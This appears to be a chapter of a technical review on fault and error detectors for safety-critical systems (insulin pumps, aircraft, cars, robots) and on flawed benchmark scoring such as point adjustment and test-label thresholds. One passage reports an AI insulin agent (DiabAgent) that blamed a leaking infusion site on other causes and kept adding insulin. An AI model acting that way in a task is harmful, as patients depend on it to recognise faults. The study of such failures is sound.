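| G_b (size only) | 80 | 51.46 | 0.36 |

The score is the largest relative change minus a constant of 0.01. From these rounded figures it comes to about 0.35, and the published value is 0.37, a difference that rounding can explain. Either figure is far above the upper limit of 0.0376, so the detector raises an alarm. The output check raised none. (The usual sign is reversed here, since a high value means that the rule "the coefficients stay close to their settings" has been broken.)

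The published scores of the faulty runs are not quite comparable with the interval, because they don't appear to have a baseline subtracted. The interval applies to scores after this subtraction, since even the reference coefficients differed from the simulator's settings by about 6%. Subtracting the baseline would not change any verdict, as the lowest of the ten faulty scores would still be about 0.2.

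The score can signal a fault but is a poor guide to its size. It was 0.37 with 20% of the dose blocked and 0.36 with 80% blocked, although the delay before the insulin arrived also differed between those runs.

### Three simulated tests

Maity and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. In the first, the insulin system, they blocked 20% to 80% of the dose for 50 to 150 minutes. Five of the ten runs also included a phantom meal.

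The second was an aircraft whose controller adjusts the elevator, a control surface on the tail, to reach a chosen pitch angle. The researchers added errors to the sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. They present this as the fault in MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes, but wrongly say it occurred on the Boeing 787 instead of the 737 MAX. Their simulation uses a textbook model of pitch control from an online engineering tutorial and does not reproduce MCAS.

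The third was a car braking for a stationary car ahead. Because of a programming mistake, the controller stored one of its settings in 8 bits instead of 16, so large values didn't fit. In a typical overflow, 300 would become 44. The mistake made the car brake less firmly.

The last column gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity, calculated from the number of runs.

| Test | Coefficient check | Output check | Range for the true sensitivity |
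|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked insulin | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Faulty aircraft sensor | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 56% to nearly 100% |
| Braking error | 11 of 11 | Not reported | 72% to 100% |

The margin between faulty and normal runs was much smaller in the aircraft results than in the insulin results. The interval for normal runs was 0.0299 to 0.1116. The missed fault scored 0.11, just inside the interval, and the weakest detected fault scored 0.13. A larger set of normal runs might have produced a slightly wider interval, which could have caused more faults to be missed.

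In the braking test, unlike the others, the fault was in the controller. Changing a car's software doesn't change its mass or brakes, so equations for the car alone would keep the same coefficients. The fault can show up in the fitted model only if the model describes the car and its controller together.

### What the tests leave open

The paper reports sensitivities of 100%, 90% and 100% but mislabels them "positive predictive values". The tests could not measure positive predictive value, or precision, because every run contained a fault. Every alarm was therefore correct, so precision was 100% by design, even for the aircraft.

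For the same reason, the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 31 out of 31, one more than the published total. Maity and colleagues argue that in systems that can kill people, the share of errors detected matters far more than other measures. But people stop responding to a device that keeps raising false alarms. Even with a true 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise a false alarm about every two and a half days if it estimated the coefficients every three hours.

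Another problem with the insulin test is that the faulty runs used less insulin per gram of food than the error-free runs. All ten faulty runs used 7.5 units of insulin and 20 grams of food, or 0.375 units per gram, while the 12 error-free runs used between 0.42 and 1.4 units per gram. This difference may have caused some of the change in the coefficients, because a simplified model often needs different coefficients to fit different situations. An error-free run with 7.5 units and 20 grams would have shown whether it did, but the published tests don't include one.

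The output check was also a weak baseline. In the 2023 paper, it required glucose to stay above 70 mg/dL. Blocked insulin makes glucose rise, at least until the insulin is released, so a rule about low glucose is badly suited to catching the blockage. By contrast, the simple monitor that Zhou and colleagues tested also had an upper limit of 180 mg/dL.

A fairer test would have compared refitting with an ordinary residual detector that uses the same equations. The network finds new coefficients because the old ones no longer fit the glucose readings, and a poor fit means large residuals. The 2023 paper plots a faulty run in which glucose stays within the safe range but clearly departs from the original model's prediction. A residual detector might have caught that run without refitting. Refitting could still be better for detecting small, lasting changes or identifying which part of the system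 has changed, but the tests don't show this.

They also provide little evidence about machine learning. The aircraft had a PID controller, a conventional formula that responds to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The insulin runs used one fixed dose and one fixed meal. The faults were in a cartridge, a sensor and a line of code, not in a trained model's decisions. If a learned controller chose a bad dose and the pump worked properly, the body's response to insulin would not change. As in the braking test, the fitted model would have to include the controller to detect the error, and nobody has simple known equations for a neural network.

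Maity and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the data used to estimate the coefficients, and that the effect of the amount of data needs more study. This caution is fair, given that they used six runs for the interval. Their tests support only the claim that large faults in a simulated process can move the fitted coefficients a long way while the output still satisfies a safety rule.

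### A broken pump or a changed body?

In real patients, the hardest problem may be that the body's coefficients change even without a fault, because illness, exercise and the time of day all affect how strongly insulin works. A conformal interval assumes that new normal data is exchangeable with the old, so an interval built from runs in a week without illness doesn't protect against false alarms during a fever. Collecting runs from all these conditions would make the interval more reliable but also wider, so small faults would fall inside it and go undetected.

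Glucose readings can't determine some coefficients individually. In the equations above, halving p₂ halves s, and doubling G_b doubles the effect of s on glucose, so making both changes leaves the predicted glucose curve the same. The readings can therefore determine only the product of p₂ and G_b. Unless something else, such as a separate measurement, fixes one of the two, infinitely many pairs of values fit equally well, contrary to Maity and colleagues' argument that training finds a single best solution. The estimates could drift from one pair to another with no change in either the patient or the pump. In the worked case, the product itself fell by 39%, so such drift doesn't explain the change. A safer detector would monitor only combinations of coefficients that the data can determine.

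*DiabAgent* (2026) shows that a controller can misread a weak response to insulin. It tested an AI agent that managed insulin for simulated patients, including an adolescent girl with a leaking infusion site and a sensor that sometimes drifted. The agent noticed the sensor problem but repeatedly blamed the weak response on unreported food or changing insulin needs. It replaced the infusion set almost 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. When the leak returned about 24 and 48 hours into the test, the agent kept adding insulin and didn't replace the set again.

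A coefficient check would have the same ambiguity, since a leak and a fever can both make insulin look weaker. But it doesn't always need to identify the exact cause. As *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes, most infusion-set faults have the same remedy, which is to put a new set in a fresh patch of skin. An alarm to check the infusion set is therefore useful even if it can't distinguish a slipped tube from a leaking site. Researchers have already tried detectors of failed infusion sites on people wearing automated insulin systems, so it would be feasible to test the coefficient check clinically and count its false alarms.

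The laboratory behind the method has since used patient data to study a different problem with a different technique. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, tried to detect snacks that people with type 1 diabetes had eaten without telling their insulin system. They used records of 55 snacks from five patients. They used the equations for glucose and insulin to derive a measure of how the two signals were related, turned it into small greyscale images, and trained a classifier for each patient to tell snack periods from later periods without food. The study doesn't replicate the earlier results, and because each classifier learns from labelled examples of the event it has to find, the study can't show whether refitted coefficients would catch an unforeseen fault. The group's 2026 successor to the coefficient check,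 which has its own benchmarks, comes closer to testing that.

All of these methods need equations for the process, which physiologists and engineers have worked out for glucose, aircraft and wind turbines. No such equations connect the brightness values in a head scan to the presence of a bleed, so the Danish hospital could not have used a physical model to check RAPID ICH.

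## Can a detector catch errors that leave each signal looking normal?

A partly blocked insulin pump can leave glucose in the healthy range while changing how glucose responds to insulin. If a fault changes only the relation between signals, checking each signal separately won't reveal it.

Suppose two signals, x and y, are each +1 half the time and −1 half the time. In normal operation y always equals x, but after a fault y always equals −x.

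| Readings | Normal | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| x = +1, y = +1 | 50% | 0% |
| x = +1, y = −1 | 0% | 50% |
| x = −1, y = +1 | 0% | 50% |
| x = −1, y = −1 | 50% | 0% |

A signal's marginal distribution is its distribution on its own, and the joint distribution is the distribution of the pairs (x, y). The fault leaves both marginals at 50–50 but changes the joint distribution, so that x and y always have opposite signs instead of the same sign. If the readings are otherwise random, a detector that watches only x or only y can't beat chance, however much data it collects. A detector that multiplies x by y gets +1 at every normal step and −1 at every faulty one, so it catches the fault at the first faulty step.

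Real signals rarely match this exactly. Suppose y equals x 90% of the time in normal operation and 50% of the time after the fault. One mismatch is then weak evidence of a fault, but a detector can count the matches over 20 steps and raise an alarm if there are 14 or fewer. If the steps are independent, it will flag 98% of faulty windows and about 1% of normal ones, though collecting the 20 steps delays the alarm.

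A brain-bleed detector could start marking the wrong scans without changing how many it marks. At a Danish hospital, RAPID ICH marked 258 of 844 scans, including 55 of the 63 with a bleed. If a software fault made it mark 258 scans at random, they would include only about 19 of the bleeds. A monitor that tracked the total numbers of marks and bleeds would miss the fault, because neither would change. Detecting it would require comparing the marks with the radiologists' findings scan by scan.

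Researchers who study sensor data already have names for anomalies that leave each signal looking normal. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) calls them inter-metric anomalies and traces the category to a 2021 paper. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls them channel-correlation anomalies and distinguishes five kinds.

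### Unknown unknowns as changed equations

Banerjee and Gupta, who helped develop the coefficient check in the previous section, created a definition, a set of benchmarks and a detector for faults that leave each signal looking normal. They presented this work in *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

To the usual requirement that nobody foresaw the situation, their definition of an unknown unknown adds that it changes the system's dynamics without shifting the distribution of the data. A summary of *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* on the website Paper Notes gives the formal version. Let P_t(x) be the distribution of the readings at time t, P(x) their usual distribution, and ω(t) the coefficients of the equations that govern the system. A window of data contains an unknown unknown if

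P_t(x) ≈ P(x) throughout the window, but ω(t) ≠ ω(t + τ).

A conventional anomaly is the reverse, with a shifted distribution and constant coefficients.

| | Coefficients constant | Coefficients change |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution unchanged | Normal operation | Unknown unknown |
| Distribution shifts | Conventional anomaly | Covered by neither definition |

The last cell probably contains many real faults. A badly blocked pump weakens the response to insulin and also raises glucose. Even when a controller offsets the effect on glucose, the distribution of doses shifts.

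The formula also doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw the fault. A blocked tube can satisfy the formula even though pump makers know that tubes block. So a detector that does well by this definition can find changed relations without having seen examples of them. This is useful for catching unexpected errors, though many unexpected errors will be of other kinds.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks whose training data contain conventional anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and whose test data contain both. According to the summary, six are simulated. Two of these involve drones. Another two involve the F-8 Crusader, a 1950s American jet fighter, and their names (F8Stuck and F8Slow) suggest a control surface that jams or responds late. The last two simulate insulin delivery with the phantom meals and cartridge faults described earlier. Of the two real datasets, one records a blocked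 tube in a Medtronic insulin system and the other records brain activity during epileptic seizures.

The seizures are an odd choice because doctors have known about epilepsy for millennia and a seizure often produces large rhythmic waves visible in a single channel of the recording.

### Recovering the equations from the readings

The earlier coefficient check needed an expert to supply the form of the equations. Banerjee and Gupta's new detector, SPIE-AD, finds the form from the data using sparse identification. The F-8 is a standard example for this technique, and *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017) used this example to test automatic flight control.

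Let x₁ be the angle of attack, x₂ the pitch angle, x₃ the pitch rate and u the deflection of the tail surface. *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos* (2026) gives this equation for the pitch rate:

dx₃/dt = −4.208x₁ − 0.396x₃ − 0.47x₁² − 3.564x₁³ − 20.967u + 6.265x₁²u + 46x₁u² + 61.4u³

To find this equation from the readings, a program can start with a list of every term that might belong in it. With four variables and products of up to three factors, there are 35 candidates, including a constant. The program estimates the rate of change from the readings, finds the weights that fit best, drops the terms with small weights and fits the rest again. The technique is called sparse because it keeps few of the candidate terms. The complete F-8 model has three equations and uses 20 of the 105 possible coefficients.

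Estimating fewer coefficients also takes less data. In the 2017 tests, sparse identification needed far less training data than a neural network to control the simulated F-8 well, and the same was true of a newer variant in the 2026 work.

Now suppose that damage lets the tail surface move only half as far as the autopilot commands. A program that fits the equation to the commanded u will find −10.5 in place of −20.967, 11.5 in place of 46 and 7.7 in place of 61.4, while the terms without u stay the same. The pattern of changes points to the tail as well as revealing the fault. (If the autopilot compensates with larger commands, the distribution of u shifts, and the fault moves into the last cell of the table above.)

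SPIE-AD fits such equations to one window of readings after another. Sensor noise makes the coefficients jump about between windows even when nothing is wrong. To steady them, the summary explains, a small neural network adjusts the surviving coefficients, each within a set fraction of its first estimate, until the equations reproduce the readings. SPIE-AD then compares the coefficients ω of a new window with the coefficients ω₁, …, ω_N from N normal windows:

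ρ = (ω₁·ω + … + ω_N·ω) / N,

where each product multiplies matching coefficients and adds the results. It raises an alarm if ρ falls outside a conformal interval set from other normal windows. No step requires a labelled fault.

This score is the dot product of ω and the average normal coefficients, so it stays the same when ω changes at right angles to that average. For example, if the averages are 3 and 4, a typical window scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A fault that changes the coefficients to 5 and 2.5 also scores 3 × 5 + 4 × 2.5 = 25, so SPIE-AD doesn't flag it.

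Large coefficients also dominate the score. In the F-8 equation, a 10% drop in the coefficient of 61.4 lowers ρ by about 377, but losing the −0.396x₃ term, which damps the aircraft's pitching, lowers it by only 0.16. Rescaling the coefficients before computing the score would help with this second problem, and measuring the distance from the average would fix the first.

### One correct flag, scored at 95%

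Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD outperformed the other detectors on all eight benchmarks and on six further real datasets. They also argue that its competitors' published scores depend on two unrealistic scoring practices.

Researchers usually score these detectors step by step with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Point adjustment changes the score by counting every step of a fault as flagged if the detector flags any of them. If a fault lasts 100 steps, and a detector flags one of them and wrongly flags 10 normal steps, point adjustment raises its F1 from about 0.02 to 0.95.

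| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps flagged | 1 | 100 |
| Faulty steps missed | 99 | 0 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Sensitivity | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 1.8% | 95.2% |

The practice began with a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. The motive is sensible because, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, an alert at any point during a fault may be enough for someone to react in time. By that standard, the detector in the example caught the fault. But an operator would still have received 11 alerts, only one of them real, and the adjusted precision of 90.9% doesn't reflect this. The adjusted score is also the same whether the alert comes at the first step or the hundredth, when the aircraft may already have crashed.

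Long faults make the inflation worse. In a recording of 10,000 steps with one fault lasting 1,000 steps, a detector that flags 1% of steps at random will flag about 10 steps of the fault and 90 others. Its F1 is 1.8% without adjustment and 95.7% with it.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens on the benchmarks researchers use. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores in Kim and Choi's paper had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment.

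Kim, Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which credits the whole fault only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) notes that K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment and K = 100 gives no credit for missed steps. In the first example above, any K above 1 leaves the F1 at 1.8%.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers

The other practice is to use the test data's labels to choose the detector's threshold, which Banerjee and Gupta describe as data leakage. Suppose a detector's suspicion scores stay below 5 on error-free training data, so an engineer sets the threshold at 5. Conditions then change a little before a test of 100 steps, in which the 90 normal steps score between 6 and 8 and the 10 faulty ones score 9. The detector flags all 100 steps, so its precision is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

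A researcher who can see the labels will move the threshold to 8.5 and report an F1 of 100%. The detector has some merit, since its scores did separate faulty steps from normal ones, but nobody could have chosen 8.5 in advance without an example of the fault.

Tuning the threshold also guarantees a minimum F1, because the researcher can always set it low enough to flag every step. If a share p of the steps is faulty, flagging them all gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). In PSM, a widely used set of server measurements, 27.8% of the test steps are labeled anomalous, so even a worthless detector can score at least 43%.

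To show how much the two practices alone can achieve, Banerjee and Gupta tested a method that involves no learning, which the summary calls AnomalySimpleton. It calculates statistics such as the mean and standard deviation for one window of training data, then flags any test window whose statistics differ by more than a set percentage. They chose the window and the percentage by searching on the test set. With both practices allowed, this method matched or beat the published detectors. The published detectors did much worse on the eight new benchmarks when neither practice was used.

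AnomalySimpleton shows that a high score under these rules is no evidence that a detector has learned anything. The published detectors may still be useful, but a fair comparison depends on how they set their thresholds without test labels. Each could use the same kind of rule as SPIE-AD, such as a threshold that 95% of normal windows stay below. A detector without such a rule might fail because it has no threshold, even if its anomaly scores are good.

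Kim, Choi and colleagues found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing detectors even without point adjustment, so banning the adjustment doesn't validate the older results.

Some newer work drops point adjustment and uses measures that need no threshold. *PaAno* (2026), for example, reports four such measures. But even with better measures, results can be misleading if researchers try several random versions of a detector and publish only the best. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) ran detectors with no skill on 250 recordings from a public archive and counted how often they reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors.

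| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credits flags near the fault) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The AUROC row shows that testing a detector on very few faults can be misleading. Each recording contains a single anomaly, so a lucky stretch of random scores can put nearly all of the anomaly's steps near the top of the ranking. The precision-recall measure is less vulnerable to this because anomalies make up only about 0.3% of a typical recording, so random flags are nearly always wrong. Lyu recommends reporting single runs or disclosing the number of attempts.

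### What "no distribution shift" can mean

Banerjee and Gupta's strongest claim is that existing detectors are ill-suited to unknown unknowns because they look for a distribution shift where there is none. The claim that there is no shift can be true only of each signal taken separately.

SPIE-AD calculates its coefficients only from a window of readings. If a fault left the joint distribution of whole windows unchanged, the coefficients would have the same distribution before and after the fault, and SPIE-AD would flag faulty windows as often as normal ones. So every fault that SPIE-AD can detect must change the joint distribution, and another detector that uses the same windows could in principle detect it too.

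The evidence for "no shift" fits this reading. According to the summary, Banerjee and Gupta compared normal and faulty data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and found no significant difference. The standard form of that test compares one signal at a time, so it would find no difference in the x and y example. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two distributions are equal, especially when the faulty stretch is short.

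The joint distribution covers the order of readings as well as their combinations. For example, a fault might make a signal that alternates between +1 and −1 hold each value for two steps. Its marginal distribution would stay the same, but a detector that compared neighbouring readings would catch the fault at the first repeated value, even if it monitored only that signal.

Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, tested whether ordinary detectors can find such faults. They simulated nine sine waves, shifted in time relative to one another, and added the same random noise to all nine. They then created one fault by reversing the sign of the noise in some signals, much like changing y = x to y = −x, and another by shifting some signals in time. Both faults left the distribution of values in each signal unchanged.

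The detectors trained only on fault-free data. Some versions process all the signals together, and others process each signal separately. CrossAD and CATCH are recent, fairly complex detectors. The linear autoencoder is about the simplest network that can compress a window and rebuild it. These are the average AUROCs.

| Detector | How it reads the signals | Reversed noise | Moved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
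| Linear autoencoder | Together | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| CATCH | Partly together | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CrossAD | Together | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Linear autoencoder | One at a time | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| CrossAD | One at a time | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A detector with no equations can find a fault that leaves each signal's distribution unchanged, but it has to process the signals together. CrossAD does this and still hardly beat chance on the reversed noise. The linear autoencoder's AUROC on the same fault was close to 1 when its compressed version of the window was large enough and below 0.7 otherwise. An engineer with no examples of the fault would have trouble choosing that size.

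A detector that checks signals in pairs can also miss a change in how the signals are related. Let x and y be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let a third signal z equal x times y. After a fault, z equals −x times y. Any two of the three signals behave like independent coin flips both before and after the fault, so only a detector that examines all three together can detect the change. With 25 signals there are 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, so searching all possible relations soon becomes impractical.

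This is a better argument for SPIE-AD than the supposed absence of a shift. Physical laws usually connect a few variables in a few ways, so a detector can use a sparse equation to identify which relations to check. The benefit should be greatest when data are scarce. When the process has no simple equation, the search for one may go wrong, and a general detector may do better.

### Do the usual benchmarks contain such faults?

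Banerjee and Gupta report that most existing anomaly datasets show a distribution shift between normal and anomalous data, so good results on them are weak evidence that a detector can catch hidden changes in the relations between signals. Pinet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently.

One study examined eight widely used benchmarks from water systems, spacecraft, computer servers and solar weather. For each labelled anomaly, it checked whether any signal moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and whether the correlation between any two signals changed by more than 0.1. Of the 373 anomalies long enough for both checks, every one that changed a correlation by that much also moved at least one signal past the three-standard-deviation threshold.

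That result is weaker than it sounds, because the first check is very easy to pass. An anomaly that lasts 100 steps in 25 signals contains 2,500 readings, and if they followed a bell curve, about seven would lie beyond three standard deviations by chance. With stricter limits, Pinet and colleagues found some anomalies that changed only the correlations, but never more than 34 of the 373. Their checks also compared signals only in pairs.

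Their second measure is more convincing. For each anomaly, they calculated the share of its steps at which at least one signal was beyond the limit. With 25 independent signals, chance would give about 7%. On six of the eight benchmarks, this share averaged between 79% and 100% for anomalies that had passed both checks. The exceptions were two NASA spacecraft sets, where nearly all the signals are on–off values and standard deviations mean little. A different test, for unusual patterns in single signals, found most of the anomalies there too.

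Pinet and colleagues then compared the two versions of CrossAD on seven of the benchmarks. Reading the signals together never improved the results, and it made them much worse on one set of water-quality data. The benchmarks probably hardly test relations between signals, so these scores alone could mislead a buyer into thinking that such relations don't matter.

Before this dispute, Wu and Keogh (2020) had already argued in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that most recordings in these popular collections had at least one of four faults. As Pinet and colleagues list them, some anomalies were trivially easy to find, some recordings contained unrealistically many anomalies, some labels were wrong, and anomalies tended to come at the end because the machine had run until it failed. Wu and Keogh released the UCR archive as a replacement, and Lyu's 250 recordings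 come from it.

These complaints also apply to part of the evidence for SPIE-AD. According to the summary, its six additional datasets were SMD (server data), two from NASA, and one each from Yahoo, Numenta and UCR. Wu and Keogh had criticised all of them except UCR, which they offered as a replacement. Each UCR recording contains only one signal, so it can't test whether a detector notices a changed relation between signals. Good results on these six datasets may show that SPIE-AD also catches ordinary anomalies, but evidence that it achieves its main purpose has to come from the eight new benchmarks.

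Six of those are simulations, which may favour SPIE-AD. The textbook F-8 model consists of short polynomial equations, the kind that sparse identification is designed to find. If the benchmark uses that model, SPIE-AD's assumptions are true by construction, which they won't be for a real aircraft or patient. The recordings of blocked tubes and seizures are therefore the more informative tests, even though there are only two.

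The comparison would be more useful with a simple linear autoencoder that reads all the signals together. Pinet and colleagues show that complex detectors can miss faults that this kind of autoencoder finds, so the failure of the published detectors doesn't establish that equations are necessary. If the autoencoder took its threshold from the same normal windows as SPIE-AD and still missed the faults, the case for recovering equations would be much stronger.

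## How are black-box error detectors tested on safety-critical tasks?

As with sensor data, a detector's score on a driving, robot or medical task depends heavily on how the test is set up. Suppose a hospital wants to test a detector of RAPID ICH's errors. The test has to use that product, because the best detector for one model can be a poor choice for another. It also has to give the detector only what the hospital would have, the scan and the mark. It must include kinds of error that the detector's designer has not seen, or it will measure only how well the detector recognizes known faults. The threshold has to come from a rule fixed before anyone looks at the test labels. Someone also has to decide how much harm a missed error and a false alarm would each do, since changing the threshold to reduce one tends to increase the other.

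The test also needs a definition of an error. This is easy for a yes-or-no answer but harder for a model that outlines a tumour, because no outline matches an expert's exactly. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) measures the error as 1 minus the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 have a Dice score of 0.8 and an error of 0.2.

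### Driving: strange images and missing boxes

Researchers at AST 2026, a software-testing conference, presented a benchmark of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. They created the unfamiliar images using three artificial weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack. Detectors that measure distance from normal images did best overall, closely followed by those that estimate probability density. Detectors based on reconstruction error were less consistent. Because the benchmark counts every altered image as something to catch, it can't measure how many driving errors each detector would find.

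Other driving benchmarks test whether a detector can mark unknown objects in an image. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five of them, which contain animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris on the road. Their usual measures count pixels, and a large animal covers many more than a small box, so a detector could miss the box and still score well.

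Some tests leave out dangerous cases. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the standard benchmark for object detectors, the networks that draw labelled boxes around objects. The benchmark scores only the boxes that the network draws, so if the network misses a camel on the road, the miss has no effect on the AUROC. For a network trained on driving scenes, up to 59% of the images in one set of unknown objects had no boxes. Montoya and colleagues also found that the supposedly unknown sets included objects the network had been trained to detect, such as people, so the benchmark had counted some correct boxes as errors.

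They removed those images and added measures of how many unknown objects the network detected, missed or misclassified as known ones. Unknown objects that resembled the training classes were easier to locate than less similar ones, but more often received a wrong label. An error detector that checks only the network's boxes can't flag an object that has no box, so a black-box test should also check for errors where the network reports no object.

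### Driving: alarms per minute and crashes avoided

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on four planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. Using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, they counted a path as dangerous if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. Between 7% and 8% of paths were dangerous by this standard.

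They compared three main detectors. A simple rule checks whether the planned path overlaps the planner's own predictions of where other road users will go. RiskMonitor-T is a small network that reads the planner's internal activations. RiskMonitor-G reads the same activations and the predicted positions of the other road users. Both networks learned from examples of dangerous paths. They were tested on driving sequences left out of their training, but no type of failure was left out. None of the detectors is strictly black-box, although the rule comes closest.

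RiskMonitor-G had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on all four planners. Xiong and colleagues then grouped consecutive alarms into events and counted the false events per minute of driving. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. Catching 71% to 84% required a false alarm every 30 seconds, which is more often than drivers would accept if each alarm made the car brake.

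The test recordings total 50 minutes, which is too short to measure false-alarm rates as low as a real car would need. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, if false alarms occur independently). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

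Recorded drives also can't show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash. Xiong and colleagues tested this in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous situations from real scenes. When a detector raised an alarm, the car braked to a standstill. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision for one planner, UniAD, with 1,000 runs per column. The last row gives each detector's AUROC for detecting dangerous paths in the same simulator.

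| Situation | No detector | Rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming road user | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Road user from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The rule had a slightly higher AUROC than RiskMonitor-T (the difference was within the margin of error), but the car crashed more often with it. The rule did worse only with oncoming road users, where an alarm has to come early to be useful. AUROC doesn't measure how early an alarm comes.

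Every simulator run contains a danger, which is the opposite of the recordings' limitation. A detector that always braked immediately would probably do very well with stationary obstacles, and the test wouldn't penalise it for stopping on an empty road. Xiong and colleagues therefore don't claim their system is ready for real roads. They also found that 11% to 21% of the dangerous paths in the recordings involved an object the planner hadn't detected. The rule has no prediction to check there, and at a 10% false-alarm rate RiskMonitor-T also caught fewer of these paths than of the others.

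A test that scores only alarms can count a monitor as a success even when the car crashes, because preventing a crash also depends on how the car responds. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an encounter with animals crossing the road. A monitor based on safe-distance rules signaled the car to brake, but the planning software scored its original plan higher, so the car kept going. It braked later and still hit the animals. The AutoAgent0 system avoided a collision by forcing the car to stop and wait.

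### Robots: learning from successes only

Robotics researchers have gone further in withholding failures, by training several recent detectors only on successful runs. They do this because a robot's policy, the network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, can fail in more ways than anyone can list.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested nine suspicion scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They also changed the conditions by raising the camera 10 centimetres partway through a run in simulation and by giving the real robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures use the best score in each setting, which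 an operator without examples of failure couldn't have picked in advance.

The thresholds also worked poorly in new conditions. On the real robot, those set from familiar runs sometimes flagged nearly every success as a failure. Xu and colleagues could reduce the problem by collecting successful runs in each new condition, but that requires knowing the condition beforehand. They also suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures, which would change the results even with the same detector.

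Speed also matters. STAC, an earlier method, samples 256 possible movements at each step and compares them with those from the previous step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, while the score that Xu and colleagues recommend took about 0.04 seconds. STAC also usually detected failures only after a successful run would have finished.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a performance measure that takes early warning into account. Its detector, FIPER, checks for a series of unfamiliar observations, which it identifies from the policy's internal activations, and for high entropy among the movements that the policy generates when sampled repeatedly on the same observation. FIPER normally raises an alarm only if both signs appear.

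The researchers tested the detector on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). The table gives average results for three ways of setting the thresholds, and for a version that raises an alarm when either sign appears. Alarm times are shown as fractions of the maximum run length.

| Threshold rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
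|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for each time step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Conformal band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| One constant conformal limit | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either sign, separate limits | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The first two rules have the same balanced accuracy, 78%. To choose between them, Römer and colleagues used a measure that they call timestep-wise accuracy:

(average credit for failures + share of successes passed) / 2,

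where a caught failure earns 1 minus the time of the alarm and a missed failure earns 0. The first rule scores 0.65 and the second 0.62, so the researchers prefer the first, although it interrupts more than twice as many successful runs. That may be right for a robot working beside a surgeon, but probably not for one packing boxes in a warehouse.

The two conformal rules guarantee that false alarms will stay below a chosen level, but only for successes under familiar conditions. The tests deliberately included unfamiliar conditions, and the actual false-alarm rates were 13% and 16%, averaged over chosen levels from 1% to 10%. FIPER doesn't train on failures, but Römer and colleagues picked the threshold rule and the length of the time window by comparing results across the test tasks, which included failures.

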